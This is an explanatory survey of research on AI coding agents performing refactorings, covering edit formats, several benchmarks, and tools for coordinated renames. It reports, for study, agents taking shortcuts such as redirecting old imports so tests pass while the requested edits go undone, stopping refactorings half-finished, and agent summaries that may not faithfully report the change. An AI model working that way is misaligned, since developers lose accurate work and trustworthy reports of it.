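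Exact matching often failed, but it always reported an error when it did. Edits by line range went wrong almost every time, and a shift of one line was enough to cause this. Approximate matching seems a good compromise only for edits with a single part. When an edit has several parts, each part quotes less text, and 39.3% of these edits went wrong without an error. Edits that named a function changed a different function with the same name 12.7% of the time, even in an unchanged file.

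Althoubi changed the files deliberately, so the table doesn't show how often agents run into these errors in normal work. The result for quoted text also depends on the program rejecting text that occurs more than once. When Althoubi let the program change the first match instead, exact matching made a wrong edit without reporting an error in 2.0% of cases.

*Copy-as-Decode* (2026) found the same weakness in 97 edits to prose and code. Replacing the first match of the quoted text produced 11 wrong results, all because the text occurred more than once. Applying patches produced no errors on the same edits, but a program had computed the patches' line numbers from the correct answer, whereas a model has to write them itself.

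### Models that miscount lines

Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *To Diff or Not to Diff?*, trained small models to write edits in different formats. The table shows the share of editing tasks that one of them, a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder, solved, averaged over five task sets.

| Format | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Rewriting all the code | 57.1% |
| Patch, placed by line numbers | 33.2% |
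| The same, with line numbers shown in the original code | 37.7% |
| Patch, placed by its surrounding text | 54.4% |
| Rewriting whole functions, or all the code where that is shorter | 58.0% |

Showing the model line numbers helped only a little, but locating the edit by its text recovered most of the loss. Cheng and colleagues attribute the rest to patches being fragments, which can start in the middle of a loop and end in the middle of a condition, while models have mostly learned from complete code. Choosing between rewriting whole functions and rewriting the full file cut cost and waiting time by more than 30% on long files.

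Larger models also do better with quoted text than with patches. In *Diff-XYZ* (Glukhov, Bogomolov and colleagues, 2025), models received the old and new versions of a file from each of 1,000 real changes and had to describe the difference. GPT-4.1's edits reproduced the new file exactly in 95% of cases with quoted text and 81% with standard patches. The figures for GPT-4o were 73% and 41%. Both models are now old, and training affects which format a model handles best. When the prompt didn't describe the format, GPT-4.1 often wrote its patches in V4A, a format OpenAI had trained it to use.

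Rewriting a whole file avoids the problem of locating the edit, but the model has to copy everything else correctly. Glukhov and colleagues also gave models a file and a patch and asked for the complete new file. Claude Sonnet 4, the best of them, got it exactly right in 96% of cases, ignoring blank lines. If a rename touched six files and each rewrite succeeded independently 96% of the time, all six would be right only 78% of the time. Most mistakes were small, but a refactoring should leave the rest of the file unchanged.

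### One command for the whole repository

An agent can also change many files with a single command. This one finds every file that contains `total()` and replaces the text with `amountDue()`:

```sh
grep -rl 'total()' . | xargs sed -i 's/\btotal()/amountDue()/g'
```

In the billing project, the command makes 13 edits. Nine are right: the declaration, the override, the six calls and the comment. The other four rename the cart's method. The command also misses the template, which refers to `invoice.total` without parentheses. Its precision is 9/13 (0.69) and its recall is 9/10.

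A narrower pattern such as `invoice.total` would match the template and not the carts. It would miss the declaration, the override and any call on a variable with another name, such as `bill.total()`. The agent could combine several patterns after reading the search results, but it would still have to notice that `bill` is an invoice.

A command has the advantage of treating every match alike. An agent that makes ten separate edits can mistype any of them or stop before it finishes.

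### Single refactorings in Java

Writing an edit correctly is only part of a refactoring. In *SWE-Refactor*, Xu, Yang and Chen (2026) tested whether models can carry out a complete one. They collected 1,099 refactorings that developers had made in 18 Java projects, leaving out changes that also fixed bugs or added features. The set contains 922 atomic refactorings, each a single operation such as Extract Method, and 177 compound ones, which combine operations, such as extracting a method and moving it to another class.

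After a model's edit, the project had to compile and pass its tests, and RefactoringMiner, which detects refactorings by comparing syntax trees, had to find the requested operation. The tests weren't enough on their own because a model that changed nothing would pass them. Some answers contained empty methods that compiled and passed the tests, and only RefactoringMiner caught them.

In the main experiment, the models had no tools, and each received the method, its class and information about its callers. The two best of the nine models date from 2024.

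| Refactoring | Tasks | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extract Method | 441 | 68% | 59% |
| Inline Method | 71 | 70% | 75% |
| Move Method | 410 | 19% | 22% |
| Extract and move | 142 | 21% | 23% |
| Move and rename | 21 | 0% | 5% |
| Move and inline | 14 | 0% | 0% |
| **All** | 1,099 | 41.6% | 39.9% |

Both models did fairly well when the work stayed within one class and badly when it involved another. A move requires changes in at least two classes and sometimes at every call. A move can also fail because the model picks a different destination than the developers did. The researchers excluded moves to newly created classes because a model could hardly predict those.

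In the same February 2026 paper, Codex with the GPT-5.1-Codex model had access to the full repository and completed 151 of 200 sampled tasks (75.5%). It succeeded on 82.6% of the atomic refactorings but only 39.4% of the compound ones (13 of 33). In most failures, the agent did only part of the compound refactoring or made a different change. In the billing project, for example, it might extract `applyDiscount` and leave the code working, but not move the method to `Invoice` as requested.

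GPT-4o mini, a much weaker model, did better on some of these tasks when a second copy of it criticised its refactoring over several rounds. The pair completed 115 of the 142 extract-and-move tasks, compared with 33 for the model alone. The Codex sample has only 33 compound tasks, too few for a firm comparison, but the pair's result suggests that many compound failures come from not checking the request again, which is easier to fix than an inability to write the code.

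### Changes across many files

Real refactorings can be far larger than moving one method. RefactorBench, a 2025 benchmark, tested agents on 100 multi-file tasks in nine Python repositories, with an average of 4.3 changed files per task. *SWE-Bench ProMax* has 170 tasks in Python, Java, TypeScript, Go, C, C++ and Rust, and the developers' solutions to them changed an average of 11.5 source files and 262 lines.

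One task comes from Betaflight, flight-control software for drones. A field called `motorPwmProtocol` stored the protocol for every kind of motor, although PWM is only one family of protocols. The developers renamed this and similar fields, among other changes, in a commit that touched 62 files. An IDE could have done the renaming. In another task, from a NASA flight-software framework, the developers replaced a shared header file and touched 244 files, a change that no standard refactoring command makes.

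The researchers searched for commits with "refactor" in the message and found 29,782 candidates. They discarded those that changed a single file or only a few lines. Experts then rewrote each task description and removed tests that required unstated details, one of the faults OpenAI had found in SWE-bench Verified. To solve a task, an agent must pass every remaining test.

They ran six models from late 2025 and early 2026 in two agent frameworks, the programs that run the loop and supply the tools. The mini-swe-agent framework is deliberately minimal, while OpenHands has more elaborate tools for editing files and running commands.

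| Model | Solved, mini-swe-agent | Solved, OpenHands | Cost per task, mini-swe-agent | Cost per task, OpenHands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 21.8% | 41.2% | $0.19 | $3.60 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30.6% | 38.8% | $2.32 | $4.77 |
| GLM-5 | 22.9% | 36.5% | $0.10 | $0.24 |
| Qwen3.5 | 20.6% | 36.5% | $0.93 | $0.78 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 26.5% | 32.9% | $0.37 | $0.72 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 26.5% | 19.4% | $0.60 | $1.49 |

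GPT-5.2 solved 21.8% of tasks in mini-swe-agent and 41.2% in OpenHands. That difference is larger than the gap between the best and worst models within mini-swe-agent. The researchers credit the richer tools in OpenHands. Taking more steps may also have helped GPT-5.2, which averaged 25 per task in mini-swe-agent and 115 in OpenHands. But GLM-5 took about the same number of steps in both frameworks and still gained 13.6 percentage points, so extra steps can't explain all of the gains.

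To see where agents fail, the researchers counted the files that Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi K2.5 changed. The agents changed about as many files as the developers in small refactorings but far fewer in large ones. Ninety percent of the agents' attempts changed about 10 files or fewer, compared with about 20 or fewer for the developers' solutions.

A smaller change isn't always wrong, since two good solutions can differ in size. But the researchers found that agents often edited the core files correctly and then stopped before updating all the call sites, configuration files, documentation and test data that depended on them. In the billing project, this would be like renaming the method but updating only four of its six calls. Failed attempts also took more steps than successful ones. In some, the agent repeatedly edited a file, saw a test fail and undid the edit, and never reached the remaining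 files.

The scores also reflect work other than refactoring. According to a classification by Claude Sonnet 4.6, 43.5% of the tasks also involve a new feature and 41.2% a bug fix. The results for individual languages are based on 20 to 29 tasks each, and 25 of the 28 TypeScript tasks come from one project, Angular. The best score on the Java tasks was 34.6%, even though Java has some of the most mature refactoring engines. An agent with access to those engines might do better, but the benchmark didn't test that.

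### What agents leave behind

Passing tests show that the tested behaviour still works, but the refactoring may be only half done. *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) measures both whether the behaviour still works and whether the refactoring is complete. Its 70 refactoring tasks come from ten projects in six languages, and each has an average of 18 tests and a checklist of 17 points.

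In one task, the agent must move the code that deletes a customer's domain from a web controller into its own function. The checklist covers whether the new function exists, whether the controller calls it, and whether the agent removed the four imports the controller no longer needs. It also includes a penalty for deleting the feature instead of moving it.

Claude Opus 4.5 grades each point as yes or no. An agent solves the task only if its code passes the tests and meets every mandatory point. Updating the documentation is optional. On a sample of 200 grades from all three kinds of task, Claude agreed closely with human graders (Cohen's kappa 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement).

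Every model passed the tests on 60% to 80% of the refactoring tasks. The share that passed the mandatory checklist items was 15 to 40 percentage points lower. Agents often put code in a new shared module but left the old copy in place, or created the module and connected only some of the code that should use it. They also left behind unused imports and comments that described the old structure. An IDE's Move Method doesn't leave an old copy by accident, because the edit it computes includes deleting the original.

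In a task from k6, a load-testing program, agents had to replace two methods, `SetMain` and `RunMain`, with a single method, `RunSourceData`, that returns a stored result if called twice with the same input. They were also told to delete `SetMain` and two fields that only it needed. Claude Opus 4.7 did so and updated the call. Claude Sonnet 4.6 added the new method but kept both old ones and the two fields. Its new method also ran the code again on every call instead of returning the stored result, and the model failed a hidden test in all three attempts.

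Models did worse as the developers' solution got longer, except for a small improvement above 571 lines. Many of the longest tasks are mass renames, which an agent can do with a few commands. The kind of refactoring also mattered. The four leading models solved 57% to 67% of the tasks that move code to a better place, though there are only seven such tasks. GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.7 solved about half of the 29 tasks that break up long or tangled code, and older models solved about a third.

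The newest scores come from the *SWE Atlas* leaderboard as of 22 June 2026. Scale AI created the benchmark and publishes the leaderboard.

| Model | Agent framework | Refactoring tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Claude Code | 54.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Code | 48.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Code | 46.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | Codex | 44.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | Codex | 44.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code | 32.2% |
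| GLM-5 | mini-SWE-agent | 24.2% |

The margins of error are six to seven points either way, so the order of the top five is uncertain. Progress over time is clearer. On a sample of 30 tasks, Claude Opus 4.1 scored under 20% in August 2025, and Opus 4.7 scored 45% in April 2026. Stronger models have come out since June, so current scores are probably higher.

Results also vary between attempts. Across the three kinds of SWE Atlas task, GPT-5.4 in Codex solved an average of 43.5% of tasks per attempt, but only 29.2% in all three attempts.

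### Refactorings in real pull requests

*Agentic Refactoring* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2025) examines how agents refactor code in ordinary projects, whereas in benchmarks researchers choose the refactorings. It covers 14,998 Java commits from 12,256 pull requests (proposals to merge a change into a project). Codex made 89.3% of the commits. The researchers used RefactoringMiner to find 51,412 refactorings, then looked more closely at commits whose messages indicated an intention to refactor.

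Renaming a variable was the most common operation in those commits, at 7.6% of refactorings, compared with 3.3% in an earlier study of human developers. Renaming variables, fields, parameters and methods together made up at least 22% of the agents' refactorings, and moving classes made up another 5.3%. IDEs have commands for all of these. Extract Method accounted for 3.0%.

In this study, refactorings that change only the signatures of classes, methods or fields made up 52.4% of the agents' total and 54.9% of the humans'. Those confined to the inside of a method made up 27.6% of the agents' total and 24.4% of the humans'. These figures don't support the claim in *SWE-Bench ProMax*, which cites the study as evidence that agents make only low-level edits.

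The agents seemed to refactor for different reasons than humans do. Horikawa and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini to classify the purpose of each commit, and only 1.1% were meant to remove duplicated code. The figure for humans was 13.7%, but it comes from a survey of developers at Microsoft, so the two aren't directly comparable. The refactorings also did little to remove known design problems, such as overlong methods, and the median change in the number of these problems was zero.

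Project maintainers merged 86.9% of the pull requests, but the study didn't test whether the refactorings were correct or complete.

Of the refactorings, 36.6% were in commits whose messages gave no sign of them. The true share of refactorings mixed in with other work is probably higher, because the researchers matched messages against a list of patterns that includes any word starting with "add" or "fix". A commit called "Add CSV export" would count as an intentional refactoring if it also renamed a variable. A reviewer who reads that message expects a new feature and may not check whether the agent updated every use of a renamed method.

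## How agents work out which change was intended

In the "Add CSV export" example, nobody asked the agent to rename a method. Even when a developer asks for a refactoring, the request often doesn't specify which change to make or how much code it should affect. "Tidy up the billing code" could mean breaking up `amountToCharge`, moving `applyDiscount` into `Invoice` or renaming `total()`. A developer who has just renamed `total()` to `amountDue()` may or may not want `InvoiceSummary.sum()` to change too.

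A list of references doesn't settle either point. The list for `total()` is the same whether or not `total` is a good name, so it can't show that the method needs a new one. It also leaves out `InvoiceSummary.sum()`, which is a separate symbol, even if an accountant would use one term for both.

### Rules taken from real refactorings

*CodeTaste* (Thillen, Mündler et al., 2026) tested whether agents choose the refactorings that developers chose, using 100 large refactorings from 87 open-source projects in six languages. The developers changed an average of 91.5 files and about 2,600 lines per refactoring. A few very large commits raise these averages, and the median task changed 73 files and 1,515 lines, according to LogicStar's *CodeTaste* leaderboard.

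Each task comes in two versions. One gives the agent a detailed description of the refactoring, about 1,900 characters, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote from the original commit and its discussion. The other gives only a focus area, in 38 characters on average, such as "Improve internal organization and naming" for Mockito, the Java testing library. The researchers read all the short versions to make sure none revealed the refactoring.

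The rules used to score an agent's work match patterns in the syntax tree, so they can recognise the developers' refactoring even if the agent wrote it differently. In gqlgen, a Go library, the developers had replaced the old type name `interface{}` with its newer equivalent, `any`. Some of the rules for this task match uses of `interface{}`, which should disappear, and others match uses of `any`, which should appear.

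A coding agent wrote the rules from the detailed description and the old code, without seeing the developers' new code. A program then checked each rule against both versions of the project. It kept a rule for a desired pattern only if the pattern occurred in the new version and not in the old one, and a rule for an unwanted pattern only if the reverse was true. The average task has 18 rules for desired patterns and 63 for unwanted ones.

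The alignment score combines the rules with the project's tests:

alignment = *T* × (rules satisfied / all rules),

where *T* is 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they don't. The gqlgen task has 90 rules, 17 for desired patterns and 73 for unwanted ones. In one attempt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 satisfied all 17 of the first group and 67 of the second, or 84 of 90. With passing tests, that gives an alignment of 1 × 84/90 = 93.3%. If the same edits had broken the tests, the alignment would have been zero.

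Many projects have tests that sometimes fail even when the code is correct, so the researchers ran the tests five times on both the old code and the developers' new code. They allowed an agent's version up to the highest number of failures in any of those runs.

The score can miss some incomplete refactorings because a rule for a desired pattern is satisfied by one correct use anywhere. Rules against unwanted patterns are stricter, since a single leftover `interface{}` can break one. In a task from Bytebase, a database tool, Sonnet 4.5 satisfied every rule after changing 43 files, although the developers had changed 51.

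### Detailed instructions against a focus area

The table shows the average alignment of five models. When given only a focus area, each model worked in three ways. It started editing immediately, wrote a plan that a fresh run then carried out, or wrote five plans from which a judge picked one. The judge, Sonnet 4.5, had read the detailed description and chose the plan closest to it.

| Model | Detailed instructions | Focus area, direct | Focus area, one plan | Focus area, best of five plans |
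|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 69.6% | 7.9% | 15.1% | 20.6% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex Mini | 34.4% | 7.2% | 9.8% | 4.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32.1% | 6.2% | 10.7% | 10.1% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 30.5% | 7.0% | 3.4% | 7.4% |
| Qwen3 Coder 30B | 10.7% | 2.0% | 2.1% | 2.2% |

CodeTaste has 100 tasks, so the margins of error are wide, about eight points either way for GPT-5.2's 69.6% and four for its 7.9%. Stronger models now exist, but LogicStar's leaderboard still listed only these five in November 2026.

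With detailed instructions, GPT-5.2 was far ahead, mainly because it broke less. It satisfied 89.0% of the rules, compared with 70.4% for GPT-5.1 Codex Mini and 67.0% for Sonnet 4.5. Its code passed the tests in 76% of tasks, while the other two passed in 47% and 43%.

Thillen and colleagues read a sample of the attempts to find out why. GPT-5.2 tended to edit each place with its own patch, whereas Sonnet 4.5 ran search-and-replace commands over whole folders. In the Mockito task, both models satisfied nearly all the rules. But Sonnet 4.5 had run `sed` on every Java file in the test folder, much like the command that renamed the cart methods in the billing project, and its version no longer built, while GPT-5.2's did. GPT-5.2 ran the tests less often than Sonnet 4.5, so more frequent testing doesn't explain its lead.

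Patching each place costs more. GPT-5.2 cost an average of $5.17 per task and Sonnet 4.5 cost $3.46. The researchers stopped any attempt that reached $11, which happened in 14 tasks for GPT-5.2 and three for Sonnet 4.5.

Blanket replacement worked well in gqlgen. With detailed instructions, Sonnet 4.5 used it to satisfy every rule. GPT-5.2 used both text replacement and a Go formatting tool that can rewrite code by its syntax, but left three uses of `interface{}` unchanged. In Go, `interface{}` means the same thing wherever it appears as a type, so a command that replaces every use is very unlikely to change the wrong one.

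### The shortcuts agents took

Agents that started editing from a focus area broke the tests less often than agents with detailed instructions, though the four models other than GPT-5.2 still failed the tests in 21% to 42% of tasks. GPT-5.2's code passed the tests in 87% of tasks but satisfied only 10.6% of the rules. One reason is that it changed less code, an average of 632 lines compared with 1,978 when it had detailed instructions.

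Mockito's developers had split one large package (a folder of Java classes) into five smaller ones and renamed several classes and methods. When asked to improve organisation and naming, GPT-5.2 and Sonnet 4.5 both corrected spelling mistakes in class names. GPT-5.2 satisfied none of the rules, and Sonnet 4.5 satisfied 0.98% because it happened to remove a file the developers had also removed.

Another task comes from the AWS CLI, Amazon's command-line program. Its tests used an outside library called `mock`, and the developers had rewritten the imports in 178 test files to use the equivalent that Python now includes. The focus area was to update the dependencies for this kind of testing. GPT-5.2 changed two shared files and added a small module that redirected the old imports to Python's built-in version. The tests kept working, but all 178 files still had the old imports, and GPT-5.2's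 change satisfied 3.1% of the rules.

Other attempts damaged the code. Some agents ran replacement commands over the whole repository and left it inconsistent.

Writing a plan first helped GPT-5.2 on the AWS CLI task, where it rewrote the test files instead of redirecting their imports and satisfied 60.9% of the rules. Across all tasks, its edits were about 2.6 times as large with a plan as without one, and its alignment nearly doubled. Planning also helped GPT-5.1 Codex Mini and Sonnet 4.5 slightly, although their code passed the tests less often. It did not help Qwen3, and it lowered MiniMax M2.7's score.

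On Mockito, one plan wasn't enough, and both models again corrected names. When GPT-5.2 wrote five plans and the judge chose one, the model created all five new packages and updated more than 60 files, but it renamed none of the classes and methods and satisfied 22.5% of the rules.

An agent in ordinary use has no judge who already knows the answer. The 20.6% in the last column is perhaps closest to what a developer could get by reading five plans and picking the one they had in mind. That is still far below the 69.6% GPT-5.2 reached with the full description, so the five plans usually didn't include what the developers did.

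Sonnet 4.5 scored slightly lower with five plans than with one, apparently because the five plans were worse rather than because the judge chose badly. When the researchers added the single plan to the five and asked the judge to choose again, the estimated share of rules satisfied rose from 17.3% to 21.7%, about the same as with the single plan alone.

### Whether one developer's choice is the right standard

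A project usually has many things worth refactoring, and two good developers might not pick the same one. An agent that made a sensible improvement the original developers hadn't thought of would score close to zero.

The Bytebase task shows how little information a focus area can give. The instruction was "Refactor routing system", with no mention of route names. Bytebase has routing code in both its server and its web interface, and the developers had standardised the names of routes in the interface. Sonnet 4.5 reorganised the server's routing, while GPT-5.2 removed an outdated method from the interface's routing. Neither satisfied any of the rules, with or without writing a plan.

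Some rules also enforce details that could reasonably differ. In the AWS CLI task, Sonnet 4.5 started editing without a plan and updated 144 of the 178 test files, but it imported Python's module directly instead of through the project's own `tests` module. It satisfied only 15.6% of the rules, a score that Thillen and colleagues themselves call "a bit harsh".

They had tried to remove such rules by having Gemini 3.1 Pro mark the rules for desired patterns that forced an arbitrary choice. A human expert then independently judged 30 of the rules for desired patterns and agreed with Gemini on 24, but thought five of the 19 rules Gemini had kept were arbitrary. If that sample is typical, about a quarter of the remaining rules for desired patterns penalise valid alternatives. These can't explain most of the low score, because there are fewer rules for desired patterns than for unwanted patterns,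 and GPT-5.2 also satisfied only 10.3% of the rules for unwanted patterns.

The researchers don't know how high a person would score. They could test this by giving the same 38 characters to a second developer on each project and applying the same rules. Without that comparison, the 7.9% score doesn't show that agents chose wrongly more than nine times out of ten. The case studies do show that part of the shortfall is real, because correcting a few spelling mistakes doesn't reorganise a package, and redirecting old imports avoids the work.

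The objection doesn't affect the scores for detailed instructions, since those agents were told which refactoring to make. With those instructions, 48.4% of the lines GPT-5.2 changed matched a rule, compared with 48.5% of the lines the developers changed, so other changes made up about the same share of the model's edits as of the developers'.

### When one rename leads to others

A developer who has chosen a refactoring still has to decide how much of the code it should change. In coordinated renaming, changing one name means changing others that express the same idea. In *Multi-Agent Coordinated Rename Refactoring*, Bellur, Ullah and colleagues (2026) examined 609,000 commits in 100 Java projects and found that 57% of the renames occurred together with related ones. An average group had five renames in four files, and the largest had 919.

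They also wrote to 205 developers who had just made such a change, and 30 replied. These developers estimated that the work had taken 34 minutes on average, and 16 called it tedious and error-prone. One admitted leaving the old naming in a few places after relying on memory.

Their main example comes from Apache Flink, a data-processing system that lets users add hints to a database query about how to run it. The code called these join hints, after the operation that combines two tables. The name had probably become too narrow, since Flink's *FLIP-373* proposed a hint for both joins and grouped calculations such as totals. A developer renamed the idea from `JoinHint` to `QueryHint`.

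The change involved 24 program elements, including classes, methods, fields and local variables, and updated 280 places in 39 files. The class `JoinHintsResolver` became `QueryHintsResolver`, and the field `joinHintNeedRemove` became `queryHintNeedRemove`. But the developer left public methods such as `getAllJoinHints` unchanged. Renaming a public method could break code outside the project that calls it.

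Replacing the text everywhere would have renamed the public methods too. An IDE's rename command would have handled each element correctly, but only after the developer had found it. IntelliJ IDEA suggests some related names during a rename, such as variables of a renamed class. If it finds no such variables, it renames the element immediately, according to JetBrains's manual. The suggestions follow fixed rules and don't cover everything that expresses the same idea.

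### Ranking related names by rule

Before language models, researchers tried to find the related names by static analysis, which examines code without running it. Doi, Osumi and Hayashi (2024), in *RENAS*, describe a tool that gives each candidate a score:

score = 0.5 × similarity + 0.5 × 1/distance.

Similarity is twice the number of words that two names share, divided by the total number of words in both. Distance measures how closely the code connects the names. Two members of the same class are one unit apart, and the link from a method to its class counts as four. RENAS suggests a rename if the score is at least 0.53.

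In Restlet, a Java web framework, developers renamed `getAncestorResources` to `getMatchedResources`. Three other names contained the word "ancestor".

| Name | Similarity | Distance | Score | Did the developers rename it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `addForAncestor`, in the same class | 0.33 | 1 | 0.67 | yes |
| `getAncestorResources`, in another class | 1.00 | 8 | 0.56 | yes |
| `findInAncestors`, in a distant class | 0.33 | 8 or more | at most 0.23 | no |

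RENAS gets all three right. The last name uses "ancestor" for a different idea, and it scores low because the classes are far apart. The method works as long as code that expresses the same idea is close together.

That is often not the case. On 11 Java projects, RENAS had an average precision of 36.7% and an F1 of 0.35. Suggesting every name that contained the old word had a recall of 92.6% but produced more wrong suggestions. In the Flink example, RENAS found two of the 24 elements. Its formula also could not distinguish public methods from private ones.

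### The Declared Scope

Bellur and colleagues built CoRenameAgent, a plug-in for IntelliJ IDEA that has a language model infer the reach of a rename and write it down. They call the result the Declared Scope. It consists of a pattern, which says how names change, and a guard, which says where the pattern applies. In the Flink example, the tool works like this:

1. The developer renames `JoinHintsResolver` to `QueryHintsResolver` in the IDE.
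2. A model turns this first rename into the pattern "`JoinHints` becomes `QueryHints`". The guard starts out empty.
3. The model looks through the file for other names that fit the Declared Scope, and the developer accepts or rejects each suggestion.
4. For each accepted suggestion, the plug-in runs the IDE's own rename command.
5. When the developer rejects `getAllJoinHints`, the model adds a guard that excludes public methods.
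6. The tool looks for more files and repeats the process from step 3, for up to three rounds.

The tool finds the files in step 6 by following the flow of data from the names it has already changed. It also searches the same packages, and the matching test folders, for the names that the developer has accepted. In the Flink example, this produced 61 files. The model then judged whether the Declared Scope applied to each file, and kept 26.

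*CoRenameAgent* (Bellur, Ullah and colleagues, 2026), a shorter paper about the plug-in, gives another example of a guard. A developer renames the field `duration` to `durationMillis` to show that it holds milliseconds. The tool suggests the same change for another variable called `duration`, which holds seconds. After the developer rejects the suggestion, the model proposes a guard that limits the pattern to values in milliseconds. The developer can edit this guard.

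An IDE would have made that wrong rename without warning, because its refactoring preconditions test whether the program will still compile and behave as before, not whether the developer wants the change. A guard describes when the developer wants the change, but it is an English sentence that a model interprets, so it can fail in ways that a precondition can't. The model may overlook a public method or misjudge the unit of a number.

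Instead of editing the code itself, the model in this system supplies an element's old name, new name, kind (such as field or method) and line number. Models often get the kind or line number slightly wrong, for example by calling a field a variable or being a few lines off. A small program therefore collects all the elements with that name in the file, compares their kinds with the model's answer and chooses the one nearest to the given line. If it finds no match, it reports an error to the model. The program could still choose the wrong one of two local variables with the same name in neighbouring methods, but the developer sees each suggestion before the IDE carries it out. For comments, the tool uses a plain find-and-replace.

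This division of labour prevented the usual broken references. A plain language model, which could edit only one file, caused an average of five compile errors per group of renames, while Bellur and colleagues report none for CoRenameAgent.

### How much of the rename each tool found

In the Flink example, CoRenameAgent renamed 19 of the 24 elements. Claude Code renamed six and reached four of the 39 files. GPT-4o mini, without tools, attempted one rename and caused a compile error. The shorter paper reports results for ten coordinated renames from Flink, in which developers had renamed 185 elements.

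| Tool | Elements found, of 185 | Precision | Average files changed | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini without tools | 9 | 50% | 1 | $0.005 |
| RENAS | 42 | 42% | 3 | – |
| Claude Code | 55 | 33% | 4 | $0.60 |
| CoRenameAgent | 168 | 71% | 10 | $0.50 |

The researchers ran a larger test on two benchmarks. The older one has 161 groups of renames from the projects that Doi and colleagues had checked by hand. Models may have seen those commits in training, so they also collected 157 groups from commits made after May 2025, a year after the training cutoff of their model, o4-mini. They kept only groups with at least four renames in more than one file, and counted a method and its overrides as one rename because an IDE changes them together.

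Each tool received one rename and had to find the rest. RenameExpander is an earlier static-analysis tool.

| Tool | Precision, older | Recall, older | F1, older | Precision, newer | Recall, newer | F1, newer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RenameExpander | 0.5% | 37.7% | 1% | 0.4% | 30.1% | 0.7% |
| RENAS | 14% | 73% | 24% | 10% | 35.3% | 15.6% |
| GPT-4o mini without tools | 31% | 17% | 22% | 71% | 10% | 18% |
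| CoRenameAgent | 51.5% | 58% | 54.6% | 45% | 53% | 48.5% |

The static tools suggested far too many names to change, while the plain model suggested far too few. RENAS found more of the right names than CoRenameAgent on the older benchmark, but about six of every seven names RENAS suggested were wrong. Both static tools crashed on more than half of the newer benchmark's cases, so their scores there cover only the cases that ran. CoRenameAgent missed names mainly in files that express the same idea but don't exchange data, such as two classes that handle similar events.

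### Feedback from the answer key

Only CoRenameAgent received feedback during the test. In place of a developer, a program looked up each suggestion in the original commit and accepted it if the developers had made the same rename. The program never revealed a name that the tool hadn't suggested, but each rejection gave CoRenameAgent information about the right answer, which it used to write guards, while the other tools had only the first rename to work from.

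Bellur and colleagues argue that this feedback imitates normal use, in which a developer reviews each suggestion. That fairly describes their tool, but a developer could also correct Claude Code or Codex. Without the feedback, CoRenameAgent's precision fell to about a quarter of its former value, and its F1 fell to 19%, roughly what RENAS and the plain model scored. Much of its lead in the table therefore comes from the feedback.

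The choice of model also matters. The plain model was GPT-4o mini, which is weaker than the o4-mini that CoRenameAgent used. When CoRenameAgent used the open model Qwen, it only tied with the general coding agent Codex on the newer benchmark, despite the feedback.

The benchmarks also treat the developers' commits as complete. Doi and colleagues warn that developers may have missed some necessary renames, in which case a good suggestion counts as a mistake. With CoRenameAgent, this can lead to further errors, because the simulated developer rejects the good suggestion and the model may then write a guard that rules out others like it.

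In the user study, five people used the plug-in for 28 coordinated renames and accepted 11 of every 12 suggestions on average, while the simulated developer on the newer benchmark accepted 45%. The participants may have chosen easier renames or approved suggestions too readily, but some of the difference could come from names that the original developers had forgotten to change.

In the same study, the tool took 3.5 minutes for its analysis, and participants spent another 1.5 minutes reviewing its suggestions, about eight seconds each. A session cost 12 cents. The researchers also used CoRenameAgent to prepare ten pull requests for active projects. By the time of the paper, maintainers had merged five and rejected two, and three were still open. Ten is a small sample, but these maintainers judged the renames on their merits rather than by comparing them with an old commit.

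### Following a symbol or following a concept

Agents with only text search completed all of Xu's multi-file renames, while Claude Code found fewer than a third of the elements in the ten Flink cases. Both sets of tasks are called renames, but they have little else in common.

Each of Xu's requests named one function, so the agent could tell it had finished by searching for the old name and finding nothing.

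A coordinated rename has no such stopping point. After the Flink change, `getAllJoinHints` correctly keeps the old words. An agent that renames every match will therefore change too much, but it will miss some names if it stops after the obvious cases. Claude Code may have missed some elements because, as *SWE-Bench ProMax* argues, current agents struggle to keep reasoning across many files. But even an agent without that weakness would have had to guess whether to rename the public methods.

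The developer who made the Flink change described it in the pull request as renaming join hints to query hints. Adding "but leave public methods alone" would have specified both what to rename and what to leave unchanged. Neither Flink comparison measures how Claude Code would do with such a request. In CodeTaste, GPT-5.2 went from 7.9% to 69.6% when it no longer had to guess what the developers wanted, which suggests that a more explicit request could make a large difference.

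## How well models explain and justify an edit

However clear the request was, the developer still has to decide whether to accept the result. Agents usually finish with a message about what they did, and for a large change the developer may read little else. Suppose an agent has renamed `Invoice.total()` and writes this:

```text
Renamed total() to amountDue() because the value includes sales tax.
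Updated all references. All tests pass.
```

### Three kinds of justification

These two lines mix three kinds of justification, and each needs a different test.

| Kind | In the message | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| A true account of how the code works | the value includes sales tax | read the method, or run it on an invoice with a known tax |
| A sound reason why the edit is right and sufficient | every reference now has the new name, so the rename is complete | look for a counterexample, such as a use that isn't a reference |
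| A faithful report of what the agent changed and why | "updated", "all tests pass", "because" | compare it with the diff and the log of commands |

An agent can be right about one part of an edit and wrong about another. If it overlooked the HTML template, the rename would be incomplete, even though the agent would still be right about the tax and could truthfully report that the tests passed.

The hardest part of an agent's explanation to check is its stated reason for the edit. If an agent says it renamed a method because the method adds tax, the diff shows what changed, but not whether the tax was the agent's actual reason for the new name. To find out, a tester would have to change the code the reason refers to, for instance by removing the tax from the method, and see whether the agent still chose the same name.

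A refactoring engine's list of edits always matches the change, because the editor applies that same list. When the engine rejects a refactoring, it may only name the precondition that failed. It doesn't explain what a function such as `total()` calculates or whether its new name is a good one.

### Explaining how a codebase works

SWE Atlas, the source of the refactoring tasks with checklists, also tests explanations alone in a part called Codebase QnA. This part has 124 questions about 11 open-source projects in Go, Python, C and TypeScript. About 35% are about architecture, 30% are about the root cause of odd behaviour, and 23% are questions a new team member might ask. The rest concern security and the use of libraries.

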